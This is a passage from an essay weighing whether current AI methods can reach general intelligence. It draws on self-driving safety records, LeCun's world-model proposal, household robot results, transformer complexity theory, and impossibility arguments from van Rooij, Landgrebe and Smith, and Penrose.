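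Independent researchers found much the same, which matters because a company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first had to make the records comparable, because Waymo must report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people normally report. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

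Both studies combine several years of driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes firm conclusions difficult, because Waymo keeps changing the cars and their software. He also objects to the word "autonomous", because remote staff help when a car encounters something it cannot interpret. Waymo replies that the car requests information from these staff and that the arrangement meets the industry's definition of autonomy. The distinction hardly matters for road safety, because the crash figures cover the whole system, but it matters more for judging what the software can do alone.

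### Cones and hand signals

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles, but most of its trouble in 2026 happened on them. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed from late July with corrected software. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

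California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then withdrew them from freeways in every other state but continued city rides. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

Waymo also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy in late November. The other concerns hand signals. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a collision that happened after a car had followed an officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. A human driver would assume that an officer hidden behind a van is still there and still wants traffic to wait.

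Federal investigators are asking a similar question about how Waymo's cars respond to school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars had been driving past them. Most of the known violations happened after the update. Such corrections evidently do not always carry over to the next variation of the same situation, a weakness that critics of deep learning have long complained of.

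### Slow progress on a known problem

Driving fits neither of the two bins described earlier, "soon" and "never". Engineers had an approach from at least 2005, so a forecaster who imagined the steps and added up the time would have said "soon". The first public driverless service took another 15 years and covered part of one metropolitan area. By Potter's count, Waymo now offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and it had freeway service in only five before the withdrawal. A car that can drive anywhere in any conditions still does not exist. "Never" was also wrong, at least within the areas served, because passengers take half a million driverless trips each week.

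Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving until 2022, has called the process a "march of nines". He thinks each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. A car that handles 90% of journeys makes a good demonstration, but it may need four or five more nines before it can drive unsupervised. If each nine takes three years, the work would take 12 to 15 years even if it required no new concepts. Karpathy said in October 2025 that self-driving was still nowhere near finished.

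Companies also made the problem smaller by choosing cities with little snow, mapping the streets in detail and keeping people on call. They therefore solved driving for one place and one set of conditions at a time, rather than all at once. Other obstacles to AGI could be overcome in the same way. For example, a system could do a lawyer's routine work for years before it could handle unusual cases.

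In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues more broadly that progress will be slow. He points out that Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the successful way to detect them in 1967, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is a similar problem and will take hundreds of years. Driving supports his view that some problems are solvable but take a long time, but two decades of work on driving are a poor basis for a forecast of centuries.

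It is harder to say whether driving needed a new tool. Google's early cars turned left across traffic using laser scanners, detailed maps and a lot of hand-written code, so Levy and Murnane were wrong about this example. Their case was stronger for copying a driver's judgement in general, which took neural networks trained on huge amounts of driving. Deep learning was a new tool by the standards of 2004. Since deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, self-driving cars have improved through more data, better networks, simulation and engineering, which all belong to the middle toolbox.

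### LeCun's case against predicting everything

Most of the definitions of AGI given earlier do not require a system to drive or carry plates. Yann LeCun thinks physical skill matters anyway. In a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", he argues that a machine needs to understand the physical world to reason and plan well, and that the method behind language models cannot give it that understanding.

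A language model can give every possible next token a probability because there are few enough of them, perhaps 100,000. If a sentence could continue equally well with either of two words, the model gives each a probability of about one half.

No network can assign a separate probability to every picture a camera might record next, because there are too many. A small colour picture of 256 by 256 points consists of 196,608 numbers, and if each number can take 256 values, there are about $10^{473{,}000}$ possible pictures. The scene itself also varies continuously, and the camera adds noise.

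A simple substitute is to train the network to predict one picture, $\hat y$, and penalise its squared distance from the real one, $\lVert \hat y-y\rVert^2$. This fails when the future is uncertain. Suppose the car ahead is equally likely to turn left or right, and one point in the picture will have a brightness of 0 if it turns left and 200 if it turns right. Predicting 100 always gives a squared error of $100^2=10{,}000$. Predicting either 0 or 200 gives an error of 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, for an average of 20,000. So the network learns to predict 100, the average of the two outcomes. Averaging them at every point produces a picture with two faint copies of the car, one on each side.

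Most of the picture is also irrelevant to driving. A driver has to predict where the car will go, but not how each leaf beside the road will flutter, which nobody could predict anyway. LeCun concludes that a network forced to predict everything will waste capacity on details like these, and that a better design would select which details to ignore.

The weakest step in LeCun's argument is the claim that predicting the full picture fails. Modern video generators avoid the ghosts by generating one possible future at random instead of averaging them all. In February 2026, Waymo announced that it was using a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate camera and laser recordings of events too rare to film. LeCun can answer that a convincing video may still be physically wrong, and that a robot choosing its next movement doesn't have time to generate every visual detail. This objection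 is weaker than saying full prediction is impossible, but researchers can measure both problems.

### Predicting an abstract representation

The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), the alternative of LeCun's mentioned earlier, uses two networks. The encoder $f$ turns what the camera sees into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation. The predictor $g$ takes the current representation and an action and predicts the next representation. If $x$ is what the camera has seen, $a$ the action and $y$ what the camera sees next, the networks learn by reducing

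$$\lVert g(f(x),a)-f(y)\rVert^2.$$

The encoder can keep the position of the car and drop the leaves, since dropping something unpredictable makes the prediction easier.

Unfortunately, dropping everything makes prediction easier still. If the encoder outputs a list of zeros for every video and the predictor always predicts zeros, the penalty is zero and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A language model can't collapse this way because its target is the actual next word, whereas a JEPA helps make its own target.

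There are two common ways to prevent it. One is to compute $f(y)$ with a second copy of the encoder, which slowly follows the first but which the training algorithm does not adjust to reduce the penalty. This works in practice, though nobody fully understands why. The other adds a penalty for representations that vary too little. For each number in the representation, it may be

$$\max(0,\,1-\sigma),$$

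where $\sigma$ is the number's standard deviation across a batch of different videos. A collapsed encoder has $\sigma=0$ and pays the full penalty. A further term stops all the numbers from carrying the same information.

In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta tested whether such a model had learned any physics. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as one in which an object vanishes behind a screen, and measured how far each video departed from the model's predictions. The model picked out the impossible video 98% of the time, while models that predicted pixels and language models that accept video did little better than chance. Models of this design did not repeat that success on IntPhys 2, the harder test described earlier.

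The same laboratory's V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To choose a movement, it predicts the representation that each of many possible movements would lead to and picks the one closest to the representation of a goal picture. In laboratories where none of its training recordings were made, it picked up and moved cups in 80% of attempts and boxes in 65%. It took 16 seconds to plan each movement. With Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, planning took four minutes and the arm rarely grasped anything. The difference in planning time supports LeCun's argument about computation, but people who favour his design ran the comparison, and moving a cup is much easier than cooking dinner.

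### Which toolbox LeCun rejects

LeCun's objection to language models also applies to the middle toolbox as most companies use it. He doesn't object to the wide toolbox, since his own system is a program for an ordinary digital computer. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers and learns by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. His remedy falls between the middle toolbox and the wide one because it keeps the networks and the training algorithm but changes what the networks predict.

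Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, also thinks that language models alone are not enough, but wants to keep them. He argues that a world model would add to the stored patterns, but something still has to decide where to search among them, check the results and remember earlier decisions. He would add control layers above the language model to do this. If Chang is right, the missing part is closer to ordinary engineering than LeCun believes. But much of his evidence concerns judgements about causes in text, which is not where LeCun's argument is strongest.

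LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. So far, the strongest practical evidence against his position comes from robots that run on models very similar to language models.

### Robots in the kitchen

The first successful household robots avoided most of the problem. Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, says more than 20 million of them are based on a method he published in the 1980s. The method runs simple behaviours, such as avoiding a wall, side by side without a detailed model of the room. General-purpose robots also have to pick up objects such as socks, which a Roomba can't do.

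In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 showed how a language model could control a robot arm. The engineers divided each kind of movement, such as moving up and down or closing the gripper, into 256 steps, so that a command became a string of eight whole numbers. They then trained a model that already handled text and pictures to produce these strings as if they were words. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had not been trained on web text and pictures.

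RT-2 sidesteps LeCun's argument by predicting only the robot's next movement, not what its camera will see. A movement takes eight numbers to describe, compared with 196,608 for a camera image. The drawback is that RT-2 learns movements by imitation, so people have to spend many hours operating robots by remote control to provide examples.

The company Physical Intelligence has tested this approach in real homes. It trained its π0.5 model, from April 2025, on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with a much larger amount of other data. Robots running the model then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they made frequent mistakes. Performance improved with the number of homes in the training data, and at about 100 homes it nearly equalled that of a version trained in the test home itself. This gives some support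 to the idea that robots have lacked physical skill because there were too few recordings to train them on.

Unfamiliar tasks are harder for these robots than unfamiliar rooms. In April 2026 the company reported that a newer model, π0.7, could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone talked it through the steps, although its training data included only two brief episodes with such a machine. It succeeded 5% of the time in an early trial and 95% of the time after the researchers spent half an hour improving their instructions. The model also folded shirts with a new type of robot in about 80% of attempts, although its training data included no examples of that type of robot folding anything. Experienced operators succeeded about as often when they first tried to control that robot remotely.

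Those results come from the developer, which also chose the tasks. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford researchers, was more demanding. Entrants trained their programs on 200 human demonstrations of each of 50 household chores. The programs then controlled a simulated robot through each complete chore, which took several minutes. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished work. Only details such as the positions of objects differed from the training, so the programs would presumably have done worse on chores they hadn't trained on. The score is a year old, though, and may be out of date, as the first low scores on the ARC-AGI games were within months.

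In January 2026 the company Figure released a film of a humanoid robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher without help, in a single run of about four minutes. A member of Yudkowsky's panel had been confident that no robot would put away the dishes within two years, and was right. But one successful run doesn't show how often the robot fails, just as a faultless 1,000-mile drive doesn't show how often a self-driving car crashes. A family that puts away 30 dishes a day handles about 11,000 a year. A robot that drops one in a hundred would break around 110 of them, and one that drops one in a thousand would still break 11.

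## Mathematical arguments that the tools fall short

A few researchers claim to know from mathematics, in advance, that some set of tools cannot produce AGI, whereas engineers learned how hard driving and housework are by trying to automate them. A sound mathematical argument would be more valuable than failed experiments because it would also apply to machines that nobody has built yet. The existing arguments range from theorems about the transformer to claims about every possible computer program, and those with the best proofs rule out the least.

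### Why a transformer runs out of steps

A transformer processes text in layers, working on all the tokens at once within a layer but running the layers in order, because each one uses the results of the one before. A longer question increases the computation in each layer but not the number of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, so it performs 96 rounds of computation before each new token, whether the question has ten words or a thousand.

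Theorists study this limit by comparing the network with a circuit of simple gates. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which is 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows at most polynomially as the input gets longer.

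Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the number of bits in the network's internal values grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to keep track of positions in the text. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explains that the usual proof replaces each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and stacks the circuits. The circuits need majority gates because attention computes averages over many tokens.

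More training cannot remove this limit, because the proof covers every possible setting of the weights. A bigger model with more layers still reaches the limit, but later.

### Three cups and five

Suppose a conjuror hides a ball under the leftmost of three cups, which sit at positions 0, 1 and 2. The conjuror swaps the cups at positions 0 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 0 and 2, and finally 0 and 1 again.

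A model that can write out its steps records the ball's position after each swap: 1, 2, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one swap, so producing it takes very little computation, and the model can continue for as long as it has room to write.

A model that must answer in one pass could use one layer for each swap, but then 96 layers could handle only 96 swaps. It could handle more by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take 20. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few.

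For three cups, however, there is a shortcut. Swapping positions $a$ and $b$ moves a ball from $x$ to $a+b-x$, if we divide by 3 and keep only the remainder. (This also works for the cup that stays where it is.) Write $c_1$ for the sum of the two positions in the first swap, $c_2$ for the sum in the second, and so on. A ball that starts at $x_0$ is then at

$$x_4 = c_4-c_3+c_2-c_1+x_0 \pmod 3$$

after four swaps. Here the sums are 1, 3, 2 and 1, so the answer is $1-2+3-1+0=1$, as before. The same pattern of alternating signs works for any number of swaps. Every term is available from the start, and adding them up is a problem in TC0, so a transformer of fixed depth can in principle follow three cups for as long as the conjuror likes.

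The formal result therefore uses five objects. Computer scientists call the task the word problem for $S_5$, where $S_5$ is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five things. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class of problems for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If a transformer could follow five objects through every possible series of rearrangements in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect that they differ, but nobody has proved it. (Four objects also have a shortcut. The property that five objects lack is the one that explains why there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree.)

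### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of intermediate tokens it writes. The table combines their results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe. In the table, $n$ is the number of input tokens.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
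| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

The proofs treat the written text as memory. To imitate a computer step by step, the model writes down what each step changed, then uses attention to find the most recent entry for the piece of memory it needs next. Similarly, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing $T$ steps. In the paper's experiments, small transformers learned to combine rearrangements much better when they could write out the partial results, as in the cup example.

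These results depend on two kinds of assumption, one of which researchers have partly removed. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with the softer attention used in real models can also compute anything a computer can, if there is no limit on how many tokens they can generate.

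The other assumption, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, is still unproven. As of Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, it was open even whether TC0 equals P, a class believed to be much larger. The best-known complexity results since then, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concern other questions. A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would weaken the case against transformers that answer at once.

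These theorems are sound, but at most they rule out the part of the narrow toolbox in which a language model has to answer without first writing intermediate steps. Ordinary language models can already write such steps, and the middle toolbox includes training them to do it well. A network can also get more rounds of computation without writing them out by running the same layers repeatedly, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does.

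In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal cited experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at reasoning problems inspired by the theorems. Researchers had already published a remedy in 2021 and 2022, which was to have the model write out intermediate steps. The failures showed that transformers needed to work in steps, but they didn't mean that transformers needed replacing.

The results about written steps also have limits. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. A polynomial number of steps can still be very large, since $n^2$ steps for a 10,000-token question is 100 million steps. People also need to work in steps, though. Nobody can glance at a list of a thousand swaps and say where the ball is, but a person can follow the cups one swap at a time.

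### A theorem about learning from people

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove a much broader theorem, that no learning method can produce a humanlike AI from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has an unlimited supply of perfect records, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist. Her task is only to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

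She doesn't even have to find a good one. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the ones a person might show in situation $s$. Her program $A$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution from which the situations come and $n$ is the length of a situation's description. The fraction is the program's chance of choosing a humanlike behaviour at random, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is a small margin that can be as low as $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. If ten out of a thousand behaviours are humanlike, chance is 1%. With $n=100$ and $d=2$, a program that got 1.01% right would be good enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time either, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

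Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable by showing that a solution would also solve a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different.

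Suppose, for example, that a short program labels each string by scrambling it with a cipher and a secret key. Anyone with the key can predict every label. If the cipher is good, nobody without the key can distinguish the labels from coin tosses in a reasonable time by studying examples.

Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if many attempts all failed to beat chance, almost certainly no perfect program would exist. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, with a small probability of error. The conclusion that no such learning method exists therefore depends on the assumption that fast algorithms that make random choices and are occasionally wrong cannot solve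 NP-hard problems. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's systems only appear humanlike and are "wrong in exponentially many situations". They expect critical testing to expose every such system as a decoy.

### Human behaviour is not a cipher

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the argument uses $\mathcal D$ in two senses. In the description of Dr Ingenia's task, $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can generate quickly, including ciphers that have nothing to do with people. The reduction works only if her method can learn all such distributions, whereas to build a humanlike AI it has to learn only the distribution of human behaviour.

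Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out things machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one can replace human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

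The worst cases of the problem are hard, but human behaviour need not be one of them. To repair the proof, somebody would have to show that it is, and that requires an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which no one has.

One possible repair starts from the fact that people can follow instructions, including instructions for carrying out a cipher by hand. Human behaviour therefore includes at least some examples that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy replies that the method may be easy to learn if the records include the person's intermediate working. If the records leave out both the working and the secret key, prediction is impossible, but this matters little because another person couldn't predict the output either, and AGI only has to match people.

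He also argues that a proof would have to consider a learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Learning theorists have proved that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems (the "no free lunch" theorems), but the world contains only some of those problems. Networks designed for images work well partly because they treat nearby points in a picture as related, an assumption that holds for photographs but not for random dots.

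Guerzhoy has the better argument. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything a short program can do, and he notes that computer scientists had known something similar since the 1980s. But it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the things that can't be learned. Children are good evidence that it can be, since they learn to behave much like the people around them from limited examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children are born with the right bias, but the theorem doesn't show whether engineers can find a good enough one.

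Language models also clear the theorem's very low bar. If a hundred of 100,000 tokens would be acceptable as the next one in a sentence, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, and a good model is right nearly every time. (The theorem concerns what happens as situations become longer without limit, so no finite test can strictly refute it. But its conclusion about systems built in practice looks wrong.)

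Even for arbitrary data, NP-hardness shows only that the time needed grows faster than every polynomial, assuming P ≠ NP. Claiming that the resources needed are "astronomical" requires a stronger assumption, the most familiar being the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven.

If van Rooij and colleagues were right, the narrow and middle toolboxes would both be insufficient, and so would every future method of learning from human data. The wide toolbox would still contain an AGI, because the argument assumes that a suitable program exists. Someone who understood the mind well enough might still write that program directly.

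In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts well-known criticisms of language models by what they would require mathematically. He was surprised to find that many are claims about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they sound like claims about what it could ever do. He puts Yann LeCun's argument about world models in this group because a large enough network could represent a world model but might not learn one from text.

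Claims about learning are easier to test if they name a task. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong answers. They argued that no model trained only on text could solve the problem. GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums, and the main difference between the two models was scale. Bender and Koller may still hold their general argument that text alone cannot teach meaning, but this example no longer supports it.

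Guerzhoy objects to the claim that producing general intelligence is intractable, because a physical process on Earth has already produced it. If the task is computationally intractable, then either P equals NP or life on Earth was extraordinarily lucky. Such luck isn't absurd, since even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering about it would be on that planet. The objection is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues than against some others, because their argument is about learning from records of human behaviour, which evolution did not do. Still, it makes intractability harder to assume by default.

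### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. They argue that nobody will ever build an AGI that runs on a computer, through machine learning or any other method.

They say human intelligence belongs to a whole organism living among other people, and that both the organism and its surroundings are complex systems. Such systems develop over time, exchange energy with their environment, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can describe them only partially and for limited purposes. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. So if there is no adequate model of human intelligence, no computer, however fast, can reproduce it.

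Landgrebe and Smith (2026) answered their critics in October with *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which bases the formal part of the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average stake in a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss turn £100 into £90, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the typical gambler has 52p, while the crowd's average is about £13,000 because a few people have become immensely rich.

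Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. The standard theory guarantees good performance only if the situations a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. They argue that human life never satisfies this condition, since conversations, markets and societies keep producing new kinds of situations. A system that has made few errors so far could therefore fail at any time.

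Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee of success, but this does not show that success is impossible. In their own example, a two-line program can model the gamble exactly and also play it well. If it stakes only a quarter of its money each round, a win multiplies the total by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so its typical result after 100 rounds is about £186. They fairly warn that the example is much simpler than real complex systems, but it does show that a lack of ergodicity does not by itself prevent a program from succeeding. Their argument therefore also needs the claim that nobody can find a good enough model of human life.

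Critics have answered that brains are physical systems, and that a computer can simulate a physical system to any desired accuracy. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a strong form of this principle in 1985, with a quantum computer as the simulator. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical, but they raise three objections. First, Deutsch's principle is only a conjecture. Second, a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody could measure. Third, even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one of the many paths that brain's life could have taken, so it would not predict what happens in an open world.

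The second reply is a good objection to copying a particular person, but AGI requires only a system that can do what people do. Engineers can build one without knowing the position of every particle in somebody's head, just as they built aircraft without a complete model of a bird. The third reply still leaves AGI possible. Real people also follow only one path through life and cannot predict an open world, yet they are the standard of general intelligence, so a simulated person with the same abilities would meet it.

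Landgrebe and Smith also believe that human brains respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. If so, a physical system can cope with a world that is not ergodic, and they need to explain why no program ever could. They argue that people will never find the necessary models, but this is a forecast about future science that they have not proved.

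Landgrebe and Smith also address the objection that language models already do well on tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. There were also signs that several companies' models had been trained on some of the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test whose problems are less likely to appear in training data, leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on the old test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also harder, and that a bad test cannot prove that models lack the ability. Some of the old test's flaws would have lowered models' scores, because it rejected correct solutions.

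Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail when tested on constantly renewed material absent from their training. The results on the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 and the new proofs of 2026 count against this prediction. But Landgrebe and Smith can answer that games and mathematics have fixed rules, and their argument allows machines to do well there.

City traffic is a better test, because it is full of people and nobody has a complete model of it. Waymo's cars make mistakes with roadworks and hand signals, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but a partial model was evidently enough for the cars to drive in cities with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not show which tasks require more than a partial model.

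Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can ever obtain the equations that describe a brain's behaviour. They do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had the equations. If their argument were sound, even the wide toolbox would be useless in practice.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a more radical argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument is still in use. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the idea that the mind is a computer, puts it first in a list of objections.

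The argument uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. A formal system $F$ is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every provable statement. If $F$ includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement $G$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this statement". If $F$ is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove $G$, so $G$ is true.

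Lucas imagined that somebody presents a machine as a complete model of his mathematical ability. The machine corresponds to some system $F$. Lucas works out the statement $G$ for that system and sees that $G$ is true, but the machine cannot prove it. The machine is therefore not a complete model. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

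The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made before Lucas published, is that Lucas knows only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that $G$ is true, he has to know that $F$ is consistent, and if $F$ described everything he could ever accept as a proof, it would be far too complicated for him to check. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, as the second volume of this work was being printed, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction.

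In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He preferred the first possibility but did not think his incompleteness theorem had established it.

Gödel's theorem also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves. Alan Turing observed in the 1940s that a machine can be intelligent if nobody expects it to be infallible. A language model guesses, makes mistakes, and corrects some of them, and its output is no more a consistent formal system than a person's conversation is. A program can make the same informal judgement as Lucas that a system is probably consistent, and accept $G$ on that basis, though either of them might be wrong.

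The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler answer in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. That is no reason to think Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else, and a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel statement is likewise no reason to think it is less intelligent than Lucas.

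Penrose recognised that his argument faces a serious difficulty, because brains are physical. As far as anybody knows, computers can simulate the laws of physics that apply to brains, so a brain that does something no computer can do needs a different kind of physics. Quantum mechanics alone is not enough, because an ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can, though sometimes much more slowly. Penrose therefore proposed that a future theory of quantum gravity will include a process no computer can imitate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses this process in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside its cells.

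There is little evidence that thought depends on quantum states in the brain's microtubules. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that these states would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, far too short to affect a thought. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions. Even if they are right about the microtubules, they would still need to find physics that no computer can simulate.

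If Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out all of the wide toolbox, because no program for a digital computer could match a human mathematician. It would not rule out every possible machine, though. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose leaves open that thought is a kind of computation ordinary computers cannot perform, so someone might one day build a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

The mathematics of 2026 gives another reason to doubt Penrose's argument. Penrose thought the mind's advantage over computers should be clearest in mathematical insight. But an AI helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the final proof is written in Lean, a formal system of the kind Gödel described. Supporters can reply that Gödel's theorem never implied that this particular theorem was out of reach. In that case, though, the limit may apply only to statements that mathematicians rarely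 need.

### General at what?

Another argument from undecidability defines AGI as a system that can solve any problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever (the halting problem). So no program can solve every problem, and AGI in this sense is impossible. The argument is valid, but people can't solve the halting problem either, so it shows only that the definition is bad.

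Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, develops this point into a general account. He argues that nobody can call a system "general" without saying which tasks it faces, how often each occurs, how to score them, and how much time, memory and other resources it may use. For a system $A$ with resources $B$, he measures generality by

$$\mathcal G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right],$$

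which is the average score $\Pi$ over tasks $\tau$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$. A different $\mu$ can produce a different verdict on the same system. In his view, "human-level" is no help as a standard, because people differ greatly and are themselves good at only some kinds of task. A claim that a system is an AGI regardless of the tasks is, for Majumdar, not false but undefined.

A model like GPT-5, which is strong in mathematics but cannot form lasting memories, could pass or fail depending on how much the tasks require each ability.

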